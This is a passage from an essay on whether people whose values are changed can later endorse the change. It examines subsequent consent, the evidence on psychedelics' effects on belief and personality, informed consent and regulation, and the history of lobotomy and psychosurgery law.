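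This is a fairly convincing defence of Kelly's autonomy, but her approval could be her own and still be poor evidence that the change was right, just as a gambler's faith in his system is his own but poor evidence that the system works. If Kelly's approval is poor evidence because the procedure made her more cheerful, Larry's may be too. He also became more cheerful, and may now see everything more favourably, including yoga.

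Whether being glad afterwards shows that a change was right depends largely on which faculties changed. If a procedure had improved only Kelly's memory for faces, she could judge it with her tastes and loyalties unchanged. Suppose instead that it had dulled her ability to miss what she had lost. If she had given up a close friendship, she might not miss it, and missing it would have been her best clue that something had gone wrong. She would approve of the change whether it had gone well or badly. Diet and exercise don't usually have this effect, so someone who takes up jogging can still hate it and stop.

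A change could also make someone a better judge. If Kelly now thinks more clearly, she may notice drawbacks she used to overlook. But drunk drivers often think they are driving well, so she can't tell that her judgement has improved just because it feels sharper.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, makes the point more precise. Let "better" mean better by some standard other than the changed person's approval, such as the values that survived the change. If someone hears that the changed person approves, then

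odds that the change was better = previous odds × *p*(approves if better) / *p*(approves if worse)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 per cent of people approve of moving house if the move was for the better, and 30 per cent approve if it was for the worse. For someone who began with even odds, one person's approval raises the probability that the move was for the better from 50 to 75 per cent. Now suppose that a brain procedure makes almost everyone approve of it, 99 per cent if it was for the better and 95 per cent if it was for the worse. One person's approval then raises the probability only from 50 to about 51 per cent. But regret is five times as likely if the procedure was for the worse, so one person's regret raises the probability that it was for the worse from 50 to about 83 per cent. If approval were equally likely either way, as it may be after the vampire's bite, it wouldn't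 change the odds.

### Consent given afterwards

Kelly agreed to become more creative, but she didn't knowingly agree to a new personality. Perhaps her later approval can make up for this. In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, Chwang (2009) argues that consent given after an intervention can make it permissible, just as prior consent can. He defends this partly because it might justify research on emergency patients who can't consent in advance.

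Chwang takes consenting to something to mean not minding it, which involves giving up any right to complain or demand compensation. This differs from being grateful. If a prankster throws a woman's bag into a river when a poisonous scorpion happens to be inside, she can be glad he did it and still demand payment for her ruined belongings. A person can also consent without being glad. A graduate student once cited a draft of Chwang's paper and asked permission only afterwards. Chwang hadn't wanted the draft cited, but didn't mind.

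John Stuart Mill's example of an unsafe bridge shows how later consent could justify an action. A passer-by sees a man about to step onto the bridge and, with no time to warn him, seizes him. Chwang thinks the passer-by is allowed to do this because he can expect the man not to mind afterwards.

Critics object that the man might, for example, be killed by lightning before he can consent. Chwang answers that prior consent has the same problem, since someone might trick a surgeon into thinking a patient has agreed. If whether an intervention is permissible depends on what actually happens, bad luck can undermine both prior and later consent. If it depends on what the person intervening can reasonably expect, the surgeon and the passer-by have both acted permissibly.

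This second answer is worrying if approval can be manufactured. A clinic could change a patient's loyalties without asking him and include a step to make sure he wouldn't mind. The more reliable that step was, the more reasonable it would be to expect his consent.

Chwang tries to rule out consent produced by brainwashing. He says that if someone objected before being brainwashed, that earlier opinion counts for more than the later one. But this doesn't help a child raised in a cult, who never had an earlier opinion, so Chwang adds that consent carries no weight if its cause bypassed the person's rational faculties. This condition doesn't exclude the man on the bridge, who can still use his own judgement to decide whether he minds.

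Chwang admits that he leaves this causal test "nebulous", and Larry's case makes it hard to draw the line. Sleep and exercise changed Larry without going through his reasoning, so a rule against all such causes would exclude his approval along with Kelly's. A better rule might count approval only if its cause left the person able to object. That would exclude approval produced by brainwashing but not by Larry's new diet. Whether Kelly's approval counted would depend on what the procedure had done to her.

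### Making peace with fewer options

People can also come to approve of a change without anyone altering their brains. Jon Elster, whose account Howard uses, describes adaptive preferences, which people form unconsciously as they adjust to having fewer options. They come to prefer what they can have to what may now be out of reach, like the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

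Howard's example comes from the writer A. J. Liebling. An old clown from the Fratellini family tried to explain on French television why there were so few good young clowns. He said that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs when he was a child so that he would walk comically. The father might well have predicted this gratitude. But he had also closed off much of what his son could have done with his life, and a boy with few alternatives has a strong motive to love clowning. The son's gladness might come from the value of clowning or from the need to cope, and the father could not have known in advance which it would be.

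If the father had left his son's legs alone, the son would reasonably have been glad of that too, and nobody would have had reason to suspect that he was making the best of a bad situation. The father should therefore have left them alone, and Howard can argue this without claiming that a clown's life is worse than other lives.

The same thing can happen after an irreversible change of values. Even if the procedure didn't change a person's ability to approve or disapprove, she can't return to her old self, so she has a motive to accept the new one.

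Critics can easily misuse this idea to dismiss people who know their own lives well. Harman mentions that Elizabeth Barnes objects to explaining away a deaf person's preference for her life as sour grapes. Howard thinks Stevie's mother can reasonably believe that deafness would make some of his goals harder to reach without removing them, and that many of the obstacles would come from how other people treated him. To show that a preference is adaptive, a critic has to show that the person's options shrank and that this led her to prefer what was left. It is not enough that she is content with something the critic wouldn't want.

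### When approval still counts as evidence

Approval is good evidence when people would have withheld it if the change had gone badly. One way to find out is to ask for their reasons, as Harman (2015) recommends in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*. A mother might say that having a child made her life better because otherwise she wouldn't have her son. Her answer mainly shows that she loves him. Another might describe what she gained, what she gave up and what a childless life could have offered. Her verdict deserves more weight because she has compared the two lives. Kelly could likewise be asked what she has lost. If she can't name anything, she may have lost nothing, or she may have stopped caring about what she lost.

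Being able to try both states helps, and patients with adjustable brain stimulation can do this. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, argue that doctors can use this reversibility to help patients reach more authentic treatment preferences. If a patient prefers the stimulation both when it is on and when it is off, at least one of those preferences doesn't depend on its current effect. If she prefers it only when it is on, someone still has to decide which preference to trust.

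When a change makes people more likely to approve of it, regret is especially strong evidence against it, because those who regret it do so in spite of its influence. But some treatments make regret more likely. A drug that caused depression might make people regret taking it, along with everything else they had done that year. And if a procedure removed the capacity for regret, the absence of complaints would not be evidence that the change was right. People's later judgments are more informative when some approve and others don't, and those who approve are the ones whose lives have gone better by the standards they held before the change.

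People whose own values weren't altered can also judge the change, though they have their own biases. Larry knew Kelly before the procedure and can say whether her work has improved and whether she still keeps her promises. But he may also miss the woman he married, or dislike her new interests because he doesn't share them. His evidence is strongest on things Kelly cared about both before and after the procedure. For example, if she has always wanted to be a good friend, her friends can tell her whether she still is one.

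## Do psychedelics change beliefs and values, and can anyone consent to that in advance?

Kelly and Larry are invented, but researchers have questioned real people before and after they took psychedelic drugs, and many of them say the experience changed their lives. Psychedelics such as psilocybin (the active compound in certain mushrooms) and LSD alter perception, emotion and the sense of self for some hours. Some people say they still see the world differently months or years later.

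People who say psychedelics changed them may mean that they now believe the universe is conscious, that they have become more outgoing, or that they no longer care much about money. The evidence for these claims varies a lot in quality. A change in beliefs or personality is also not, by itself, a change in values.

### How a drug might loosen a belief

The neuroscientists Robin Carhart-Harris and Karl Friston proposed the best-known explanation in *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (2019). REBUS stands for "relaxed beliefs under psychedelics". In their model, the brain perceives by combining incoming signals with its existing expectations, called priors, and weights each by its estimated reliability. Psychedelics activate serotonin 2A receptors. Carhart-Harris and Friston think this lowers the weight on the strongest priors, so incoming signals have more influence.

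*Psychedelic‐assisted therapy for functional neurological disorders* repeats their example of the common illusion that the walls are breathing. Visual signals are always slightly unreliable, but a strong expectation that walls stay still normally keeps people from seeing movement. When that expectation weakens, the walls seem to move.

Beliefs about oneself could loosen in the same way. In a simple Bayesian version,

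new estimate = (*w*₁ × prior + *w*₂ × evidence) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂)

A depressed man might rate how much his friends like him at 2 out of 10 when their behaviour suggests 8. If his prior belief has a weight of 9 and the evidence a weight of 1, a kind evening with them raises his rating only to 2.6. If a drug cuts the prior's weight to 1, the same evening raises it to 5. This is roughly why Carhart-Harris and Friston expect psychedelics to help with depression, given careful preparation and aftercare. But if the 8 came from a therapist's unfounded theory instead, his rating would rise just as much, so a person whose priors have relaxed is also easier to mislead.

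*Pattern breaking*, a review of this line of work, lists findings that support REBUS. Under psychedelics, brain activity becomes less predictable (its entropy rises), and higher levels of the brain's hierarchy have less influence on lower ones. The review adds that entropy also rises in dreaming, deep meditation and jazz improvisation. Improvising rarely changes a musician's deep beliefs, so higher entropy can't by itself show that such beliefs have loosened. *Default Mode Network Modulation by Psychedelics* counts REBUS as one of three prominent models, and the other two rely much less on the network of brain regions that REBUS puts at the top of the hierarchy.

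People's reports are harder to reconcile with the model. If psychedelics only relaxed beliefs, people should come away less sure of things, but many come away convinced of something new. *Psychedelics and Consciousness* describes a common feeling that what appears during the experience is more real than everyday life. Defenders of the model can add a second stage in which the loosened beliefs settle again. Zeifman, Spriggs and colleagues (2025) name this stage in *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)*. But relaxation alone still doesn't predict which belief a person will settle on.

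### Personality

Openness, one of the five broad traits psychologists usually use to describe personality, covers imagination, curiosity and interest in new ideas. In 2011, Katherine MacLean, Matthew Johnson and Roland Griffiths reported that psilocybin increased it. *Sustained effects of single doses of classical psychedelics in humans* reports that 52 healthy people who had never taken a psychedelic had up to four sessions at varying doses in this study. Their openness was higher one to two months later and remained above its original level at 14 months. The finding attracted attention because adults' personalities are usually fairly stable.

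The same review also covers less encouraging results. A controlled study followed 16 healthy people for a year and found no change in personality. A ten-year follow-up of 247 people who had taken LSD found positive changes only in the 23 per cent who went on to take it again. Taking more LSD may have caused these changes, or people who were already changing may have been more likely to take it again.

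Comparing psilocybin with another treatment is a better test. In a randomised trial, depressed patients had either psilocybin therapy or six weeks of escitalopram, a common antidepressant. *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression* reports that, at six weeks, openness had risen by an estimated 0.23 with psilocybin and 0.28 with escitalopram. Neuroticism, the tendency towards anxiety and low mood, had fallen by an estimated 0.63 with psilocybin and 0.38 with escitalopram. *Catalyst for change*, a 2025 review, reports that the two treatments did not differ significantly in their effects on personality.

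So depressed patients may become more open because they are recovering, whatever the treatment. Someone who can get out of bed again is likely to take more interest in new ideas. This doesn't explain why MacLean's healthy volunteers became more open, but it means that studies of patients only weakly support her finding. *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure* also found that depressed patients who had felt more insight during a session later became less neurotic and more extraverted, but none of its measures of the peak experience predicted a rise in openness.

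### Beliefs about reality

The most detailed study of belief change is *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues, 2021). The researchers recruited people online who were already planning to attend a psychedelic ceremony or another guided session. Participants rated claims such as that the mind has an entirely material explanation, or that there are other realms beyond the physical world. They did this before the experience and again four weeks and six months after it. On average they moved away from physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and towards views such as panpsychism, which holds that mind is a basic quality of all things.

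The effect size for the shift away from physicalism was 0.33 at four weeks and 0.46 at six months. Judging by the reported statistics, these figures are the average change divided by the spread of individual changes. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 63 per cent of people had moved away from physicalism at four weeks and 68 per cent at six months, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. For people taking a psychedelic for the first time, the six-month effect was 0.73, or about 77 per cent on the same assumption. Belief in fate also rose at first, but across the whole group this increase had faded by six months.

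Although 866 people took part in the survey, the before-and-after comparison includes only 122 of them. It would overstate how common changes in belief were if people whose beliefs had changed were more likely to keep answering. For example, if 20 per cent of everyone who went to a ceremony changed their beliefs, and those people were twice as likely as the others to return the later questionnaires, a third of the returned questionnaires would come from people who had changed.

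Timmermann and colleagues also gave a version of the questionnaire to 59 patients in a trial of psilocybin and escitalopram. Those who had psilocybin moved away from physicalism, with an effect size of 0.45, and those on escitalopram showed no significant change. But the difference between the groups was only just significant (*p* = 0.041), and the researchers tested only for a difference in the direction they predicted. A test for a difference in either direction would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

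Other surveys give more dramatic results because of who took part. Nayak and Griffiths (2022), in *A Single Belief-Changing Psychedelic Experience Is Associated With Increased Attribution of Consciousness*, surveyed 1,606 people who said that a psychedelic experience had changed their beliefs. The share who thought insects were conscious rose from 33 to 57 per cent. Such a sample can help show how beliefs change, but not how often. *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* reports that when Nayak and colleagues later followed people over time, they found little or no change in metaphysical beliefs. A 2021 survey of philosophy professors, who presumably already had firmer views, found no association between psychedelic use and their beliefs about consciousness.

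The experience may also matter more than the drug. In *Survey of subjective "God encounter experiences"*, most people who had been atheists before such an encounter no longer called themselves atheists afterwards, whether or not they had taken a psychedelic. The change resembles sudden religious conversion.

Timmermann and colleagues also found larger shifts in belief among people who had felt emotionally in step with others at the ceremony, and this link depended on how inclined they had been to conform beforehand. The researchers didn't measure the beliefs of the other guests, the organisers or the trial staff, and they accept that participants may have picked up their new views from these people. A retreat run by convinced materialists would test this. If its guests became materialists, the drug would be making people receptive to beliefs they picked up from the setting.

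That would also fit a finding in the study that REBUS alone explains poorly. About 37 per cent of firm dualists (who think mind and matter are separate) moved to a more moderate position, as we would expect if psychedelics relax beliefs. But people who had been undecided about panpsychism tended to come to believe in it.

### Psilocybin and the clergy

Religious leaders are an interesting test because they have settled beliefs and have built their working lives on them. *Effects of Psilocybin on Religious and Spiritual Attitudes and Behaviors in Clergy* (Griffiths, Jesse and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of psilocybin in clergy from several major religions who had never taken a psychedelic. The main comparison was between 13 people randomly assigned to start immediately and 16 assigned to wait. Six months after screening, those who had taken psilocybin reported greater improvements in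 their religious practices, their attitudes to their religion and their effectiveness as leaders.

Twenty-four participants completed two sessions. Sixteen months later, 96 per cent ranked one of the sessions among the five most spiritually significant experiences of their lives, and 42 per cent called one the most profound experience they had ever had. Most said the experience had improved their prayer or meditation.

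These clergy were unusually self-selected. Pollan recounts in *This is Your Priest on Drugs* that the researchers wanted religious leaders with "an interest in further exploring and developing their spiritual lives" and advertised in a progressive Protestant magazine for people to study "sacred experience". Gary Laderman, a scholar of religion quoted in Presbyterian Outlook, doubted that anyone could generalise from about 25 people who were mostly self-selected liberal Christians.

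The study was also poorly conducted. An audit by the ethics board at Johns Hopkins, one of the two universities involved, found that two people had worked on the study there without approval, and that one of them was funding it. Another funder, whose role the board hadn't known about, led the analysis of what participants said in their own words. The researchers had not properly disclosed or managed these conflicts of interest. Some of the money came from the CSP Fund, successor to a charity devoted to "making direct experience of the sacred more available to more people". Robert Jesse, who advises the fund, helped design the study and prepare the paper.

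The clergy may still have been right about their own prayers, but people with a stake in the answer had too much influence over a study that relied almost entirely on self-reports. Even taken at face value, the results describe clergy who became more devoted to something they already valued, which is a much smaller change than the one in the vampire example.

### Knowing what one has taken

A good drug trial keeps participants from knowing whether they have had the drug or a placebo. This rarely works with psychedelics, because their effects are so noticeable. In *Psychedelic Drugs* (2023), its draft guidance for researchers, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this problem functional unblinding. It warns that people who hoped for the drug may get worse when they realise they have had a placebo, which makes the drug look better by comparison. The therapist in the room can usually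 guess which one a participant has had, so the FDA prefers that someone else provide any therapy afterwards. The clergy in the waiting group were given no placebo, so they knew they had not yet had the drug.

Participants in psychedelic studies often have high expectations. *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects* describes an early psilocybin study by Griffiths in which every volunteer took part in religious or spiritual activities at least occasionally. During about eight hours of preparation, the volunteers were told that the session could increase their awareness and insight. Seven of the 17 patients interviewed for *Expectations and Motivations for Participation in Clinical Trials Utilizing Psychedelics* had already tried a psychedelic.

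Expectation probably isn't the whole explanation. *Catalyst for change* reports that in the escitalopram trial, patients' expectations were linked to some of the personality changes in the escitalopram group but to none in the psilocybin group. The trial had so few patients, though, that it could easily have missed such a link.

### From beliefs to values

Suppose a woman has always tried not to hurt anything that can feel. If a psychedelic convinces her that insects are conscious, she may stop putting down ant powder, but only her beliefs have changed. She would have a new value if she wanted ants to flourish whether or not they could feel.

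Few studies have tried to distinguish the two kinds of change. *The phenomenology of psilocybin’s experience mediates subsequent persistent psychological effects* (2025), a placebo-controlled study of 39 people, found that participants reported more positive changes in their attitudes to life and to themselves, their moods and their behaviour after psilocybin than after placebo. Thirty-six per cent ranked the psilocybin session among their five most spiritually significant experiences, compared with 96 per cent of the clergy. Much of the difference is probably due to who volunteered.

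These questionnaires ask people to judge how much they have changed and whether the drug caused the change. A man grateful for his experience may sincerely rate himself as kinder, while his wife notices no difference. Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, still describe the evidence from placebo-controlled trials as limited.

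The evidence for political or moral change is weaker still. The main trials measured personality, metaphysical beliefs and people's ratings of themselves, and becoming more open or believing in a universal mind doesn't imply a particular political view. There is reasonably good evidence that psychedelics can produce experiences people find deeply important, and that some people's beliefs about reality shift afterwards. There isn't yet good evidence that a dose of psilocybin reliably changes people's moral or political values.

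### Consent to an experience nobody can describe

Patients might want to know beforehand that treatment could change their values, even if such changes are uncommon. In 2021, William Smith and Dominic Sisti argued for enhanced consent to psilocybin treatment, in which patients would learn that their values and personality might change. A devout woman, for example, may be willing to risk a frightening afternoon but not her faith, and she can't consider the risk to her faith unless someone tells her about it.

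Mason Marks and colleagues, in *Essentials of Informed Consent to Psychedelic Medicine* (2024), similarly include personality change and altered metaphysical beliefs in a list of seven essential elements of consent, and say that trial consent forms often overlook or underemphasise these elements. *Practical considerations in the establishment of psychedelic research programs* also says that the forms should mention changes in personality and worldview, but adds that there is too little data to say how large the risk is.

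Edward Jacobs raised a deeper difficulty in 2023, drawing on Paul's work on transformative experience. A patient can understand the sentence "you may come to feel that everything is conscious" without knowing what that would feel like or how she would then see her present life. If informed consent requires that knowledge, a longer consent form won't provide it. *Ethical issues with psychedelic-assisted treatments in psychiatry*, a review of the debate, cites Jacobs among many writers who think that unpredictable personal transformation and belief change complicate disclosure.

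But consent doesn't usually require people to know what an outcome will feel like. A patient can agree to her first major operation without having felt the pain of recovery. A patient considering psilocybin can be told that lasting changes in belief are possible, that nobody knows how common they are, and that people who have changed tend to speak well of the change but may do so because of it. For the reason Witt gives, the consent form shouldn't list such a change as just another side effect, like nausea or headache. If she understands all this and still wants to go ahead, she is consenting to a gamble, but it seems wrong to say that she hasn't consented.

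The warning could also help cause the change it describes. *A field-wide review and analysis of study materials* points out that consent documents and conversations can create expectations about what the drug will feel like and do. A patient who reads that psilocybin turns materialists into mystics may already be leaning toward mysticism when she takes it. It would be safer to say that beliefs can change in different directions, or not at all. Some trials have instead obscured details of their design on the consent form so that participants can't guess which treatment they have had. *Modifying Informed Consent to Help Address Functional Unmasking in Psychedelic Clinical Trials* argues that this might improve the science, but at a significant ethical risk.

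Sceptics of enhanced consent reply that psychotherapy and education change people too. A student may lose his faith while studying philosophy, for example, but universities don't ask students to consent to that risk. Baylor College of Medicine's *Reviewing Psychedelic Research* (2026), a guide for research ethics boards, similarly advises against treating psychedelics as exceptional without evidence. This reply is strong when applied to personality. If the antidepressant escitalopram changes openness about as much as psilocybin does, a special warning for psilocybin is hard to justify unless ordinary antidepressants carry one too.

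It is less convincing about beliefs. The student can argue with his lecturers, take time to think about what they say and drop the course in the second week. Someone three hours into a psilocybin session is unusually suggestible and can't undo the dose. Medicines can block the experience in an emergency, but the Baylor guide also advises boards to ask how a trial will limit participants' decisions during a session, such as leaving the building. So the patient has to rely on whoever is in the room. Marks and colleagues' list includes relevant disclosures by practitioners. A therapist who believes that the universe is conscious could reasonably be expected to say so beforehand, which might protect a patient better than adding another paragraph about transformation to the consent form.

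### What regulators ask for

The FDA finalised its guidance on psychedelic trials in July 2026. *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Psychedelic Drugs for Clinical Investigations* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, says consent must cover prolonged changes to perception, cognition and judgment, and greater vulnerability and suggestibility during sessions. However, the guidance isn't legally binding and only recommends these warnings. The 2023 draft had specified changes "that persist for many hours", which describes the day of the dose. Neither the draft nor the firm's summary of the final version mentions a lasting change in beliefs or values.

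Ethics boards can ask for more. The Baylor guide suggests checking how researchers will help participants understand, before dosing, that the experience may be transformative and hard to put into words. But the guide is advice too, and it says the right approach to such consent is actively debated. Outsiders can't easily check what participants are told because researchers rarely make their consent forms public, as Undark's *Let’s Bring the Informed Consent Process Out of the Shadows* (2022) complained.

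Psilocybin remains a Schedule I drug under US federal law, the most restricted class, although some states and cities have legalised it, decriminalised it or set up regulated access. Switzerland, Australia and Canada allow some psychiatrists to treat patients with psychedelics outside research. In November 2026, Compass Pathways completed its application to the FDA to sell psilocybin for treatment-resistant depression, citing three trials with more than 1,000 participants altogether. Psychiatric Times' *What the FDA's Reported Voucher Pause Could Mean for Psilocybin Reviews* (2026) reports that the agency has apparently shelved the fast-track scheme Compass was counting on. A standard review takes 10 to 12 months. Even after approval, the Drug Enforcement Administration and individual states would have to reschedule the drug before anyone could sell it. Patients would then take it in ordinary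 clinics, where no research ethics board reviews the consent form, and Marks and colleagues say that a consent process suited to those clinics doesn't yet exist.

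## What did lobotomy teach about regulating irreversible changes to the mind?

A lobotomy can't be undone, because it destroys brain tissue that doesn't grow back. Psilocybin, by comparison, leaves the body within a day or so, and a patient who dislikes what it did to her can refuse a second dose. Surgeons in the United States performed an estimated 40,000 lobotomies, most in the decade after 1945, according to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977). Oregon passed the first comprehensive American law on brain surgery for mental illness in 1973, long after most surgeons had stopped performing lobotomies.

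### What the operation cut

In 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz heard that removing the frontal lobes of monkeys and chimpanzees had calmed them, and he decided to try something similar on psychiatric patients. He thought illnesses such as schizophrenia involved persistent patterns of thought that crowded out normal ones. *The Legacy of Egas Moniz* explains that he proposed to correct these persistent patterns by severing the nerve fibres that connect the frontal lobes with the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. He and the surgeon Almeida Lima first destroyed the fibres with alcohol. Later they cut six cores in the white matter of each hemisphere with an instrument called a leucotome, and the operation became known as leucotomy.

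In the United States, the neurologist Walter Freeman and the neurosurgeon James Watts made larger cuts and called the operation lobotomy. *Evolution in the Treatment of Psychiatric Disorders* describes how Freeman later adopted a technique from the Italian psychiatrist Amarro Fiamberti for reaching the frontal lobes through the eye socket with an instrument like an ice pick.

People use their frontal lobes to plan, to start things and to imagine what might happen to them. Freeman and Watts believed that fibres from the thalamus gave these thoughts their emotional force, and that cutting them would make a patient worry less about herself and her future. Some patients did become less tormented, but they could also lose initiative, feel less about other people and stop caring about their own future. In *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health for the State of Michigan* (1973), a case about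 a later kind of brain surgery, the Wayne County Circuit Court judges wrote of "a general bleaching of the personality" and a loss of drive and concentration. *Family influence and psychiatric care*, a history of mental hospitals in Devon, quotes the view that every patient probably lost "some spontaneity, some sparkle, some flavour of the personality".

A patient who stops caring about their own future after a lobotomy has undergone a change of values, and has lost one of the main reasons they might have had for objecting to the operation.

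### From twenty patients to tens of thousands

Moniz's evidence was thin. *A historical overview on the rise and downfall of psychosurgery* (Porfyri and Tarantili, 2025) reports that of his first 20 patients, 7 recovered completely, 7 improved mildly and 6 didn't improve. *The Evolution of Modern Ablative Surgery*, a medical review, describes all 14 successes as substantial improvements, although half were apparently mild. In 1937 Moniz called the operation "always safe" and mentioned no adverse events. Freeman and Watts's first American patient, Alice Hammatt, had been depressed before her operation in 1936. Six days after it, she was agitated and disoriented and had trouble with language, but the operation still counted as a success.

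Freeman and Watts had operated on more than 1,000 people by 1950, and Freeman later said he had performed or supervised over 3,500 operations. Asylums were overcrowded, psychiatrists had few other treatments, and many veterans came home from the Second World War with severe mental illness. In England and Wales, more than 10,000 patients had the operation between 1942 and 1954. Moniz won the Nobel Prize in Medicine in 1949. By the late 1950s, doctors were reporting serious side effects and could prescribe new psychiatric drugs, and the number of lobotomies fell sharply.

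### How doctors counted successes

Hare (1952), in *The Results in 178 Cases of Prefrontal Leucotomy*, followed patients from the mental hospitals in Bristol, where surgeons first performed the operation in 1941. Three-quarters of them had a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Hare thought words such as "improved" were vague and often relied on second-hand information, so he mainly recorded whether patients had left hospital. After a year, about 30 per cent had left, 35 per cent were better but still in hospital, and 31 per cent were unchanged or, in two cases, worse. The operation itself killed five people.

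Discharge is easy to check, but it isn't the same as recovery. Four of the patients Hare counted as "discharged relieved" had left against medical advice and were described in their notes as "not improved". A patient might also go home because he had become quiet enough for his family to look after, even if he no longer cared about his friends or his work. Hare's tables don't record initiative, affection or the patients' own opinions.

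He also had no comparison group. The surgeons chose patients who seemed to have almost no chance of recovering on their own, so any later recovery looked like the result of surgery. But Hare describes one man who had been depressed for nine years, improved slightly after the operation and relapsed within months. Seven years later he began to recover, apparently spontaneously, and went back to his old job. Some of the others might have recovered without surgery. Among patients with schizophrenia, 41 per cent of those who had been ill for less than two years were out of hospital after a year, compared with 7 per cent of those who had been ill for more than nine. We would also expect this difference if some of the recently ill patients were getting better anyway.

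American researchers tried to solve the problem by comparing lobotomy patients with similar patients from an earlier period, and estimated that the operation increased discharges by at least 10 per cent. Hare doubted this evidence too, since discharge rates varied between hospitals and decades, probably because of diagnostic fashions and staff enthusiasm. He still concluded that the operation was valuable on the whole.

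Other doctors treated calm as a success in itself. In 1969 the Indian surgeon V. Balasubramaniam and his colleagues recommended "sedative neurosurgery" for restless or violent patients because it made them "quiet and manageable". Staff in Devon reported good results in patients who had become "degraded in habits". Doctors often asked nurses and relatives about the results, and a calmer patient made life easier for both. Relatives were more likely than a surgeon to notice lost warmth, because they could compare the patient with the person they used to know. But a wife who had lived for years with a violent husband had good reason to be relieved, whatever else he had lost. The patient's own silence was even weaker evidence of success, since he might no longer have the drive to complain.

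### A man who had agreed to surgery

By the late 1960s, surgeons were destroying much smaller areas of the brain than lobotomy had. Vernon Mark, William Sweet and Frank Ervin suggested in 1967 that medical diagnosis and surgery might help prevent some of the violence in urban riots. The psychiatrist Peter Breggin warned that lobotomy was coming back, and the press reported that surgeons had operated on the brains of three California prisoners.

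The most important court case began in Michigan in January 1973. The judges called the patient John Doe. The state had held him since 1955 as a "criminal sexual psychopath". He faced charges of murdering and raping a student nurse but had never stood trial. Two doctors at a state clinic wanted to treat uncontrollable aggression in 24 such men and compare a drug that acts on male hormones with surgery on the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain involved in fear and anger. Doe was the only suitable candidate for surgery. He signed a consent form, and a scientific committee and a human rights committee approved. Then Gabe Kaimowitz, a legal-services lawyer, found out, told the *Detroit Free Press* and sued.

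The state stopped the funding and the doctors dropped the study. The judges ruled that Doe's detention was unconstitutional and released him. They still decided whether a detained patient could consent to such an operation at all, because the state might restart the project.

Doe's consent form warned of infection, bleeding, paralysis, difficulties with speech and thinking, and death. It didn't mention that he might feel less or lose interest in things, the effects most likely to change what he cared about. The judges concluded from the evidence that this kind of surgery "flattens emotional responses" and causes apathy.

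The judges held that valid consent must be competent, informed and voluntary, and that Doe's met none of these requirements. He was intelligent enough to understand the form, but other people had made nearly every decision for him for 17 years, and he testified that it was extraordinary for a doctor to ask what he wanted. Nobody knew enough about the surgery to inform him properly. He was not free to refuse in the ordinary sense, because the hospital controlled his daily life, including whether he could have a lamp in his room or go on a picnic with his family, and his release might depend on cooperating.

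Before his release, Doe had told the human rights committee that he would want the surgery even if he weren't confined, provided that tests showed it would help. He also said it would be "a step in obtaining my release". Once free, he withdrew his consent. The judges took this as a sign of how much confinement had affected him. That is plausible, but by then he had also heard weeks of publicity and expert testimony about the risks, so he may have changed his mind partly because he knew more.

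The hospital's side argued that if detained patients could refuse surgery, they could also agree to it, and pointed to 13 other patients who had written to say that they didn't want it. The judges replied that nobody had shown how those refusals came about, or that anyone had ever tried to get those patients' consent.

### The right to generate ideas

The judges also gave constitutional reasons. The First Amendment protects the expression of ideas, and they argued that this protection would be meaningless if the state could damage a person's ability to have ideas. They added that the right to privacy, which the Supreme Court had recently applied to contraception and abortion, must cover a person's mind. The state would need a compelling reason to interfere with either right, and the judges found none.

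The judges limited the ruling to experimental psychosurgery on people the state held against their will. Detained patients could still consent to accepted brain operations, and perhaps to this type of psychosurgery if it stopped being experimental.

Many legal commentators disliked the constitutional argument because it seemed to turn a patient's right into a reason for overruling him. They said that if the Constitution protects a competent person's control over his own mind, it should let him choose surgery, just as it lets him choose psychotherapy. One could reply that the ability to generate ideas is special because a person needs it to reconsider every other choice, but someone who has obsessive thoughts all day can't think very freely either.

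In *Aden v. Younger* (1976), a challenge to California's law on psychosurgery and electroconvulsive therapy, a Californian court accepted that the state could impair a patient's freedom of thought by denying her treatment as well as by imposing it. The state therefore needed a compelling reason to make a committee approve a treatment's merits. The court found such a reason for psychosurgery, which it considered experimental and more hazardous than electroconvulsive therapy. It held that the committee couldn't overrule a competent, voluntary patient who chose electroconvulsive therapy.

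### Oregon, California and the national commission

Under Oregon's law, the governor appointed a nine-member board of medical and lay members. The board first held a hearing on whether the patient's consent was voluntary and informed, and the patient had a right to a lawyer. It then considered the operation, which it could approve only if other treatments had failed. If a patient was unable to consent, a guardian could do so for them.

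California didn't accept a guardian's consent, so patients who couldn't decide for themselves, and all children, couldn't have the operation. But it didn't assume that a psychiatric diagnosis made someone incapable of deciding. A court had to approve any operation on a prisoner. For other patients, a 1976 act required three doctors to agree both that the patient could consent and that surgery was the least drastic option left. The surgeon had to wait at least 72 hours after the patient consented in writing.

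Congress had asked a national commission on research ethics to find out whether psychosurgery should be allowed. The psychologist Elliot Valenstein reviewed the research for the commission and found it poor. Of 152 articles reporting results, 54 per cent included no objective tests, and some of the rest gave only an IQ score. He estimated from a survey that American surgeons performed about 400 operations a year, and that four surgeons had done almost half of those reported in 1973.

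The Commission also paid two independent teams to examine 61 patients. One team, led by Allan Mirsky and Maressa Orzack, examined 27 people who had undergone various operations, most of whom had been depressed or obsessive-compulsive. Fourteen had done very well and said they would have the surgery again in similar circumstances, and another seven had improved moderately. Hans-Lukas Teuber and Suzanne Corkin's team examined 34 people after cingulotomy, which destroys a small area of the cingulate, a region of the brain. Nine of the 11 who had suffered persistent pain were almost or completely free of it, and five of the seven whose main symptom was depression had at least partial relief. Results in the other 16 were mixed.

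These studies were better than most earlier work, but they had serious limits. Mirsky's team saw only patients who had answered a letter from their surgeon and agreed to take part, and satisfied patients may have been more willing to do so. The team also had just eight patients for comparison. Teuber's team tested 18 people before and after surgery, but only up to 18 months afterwards. Teuber also warned that the surgeons' devotion might account for part of the benefit.

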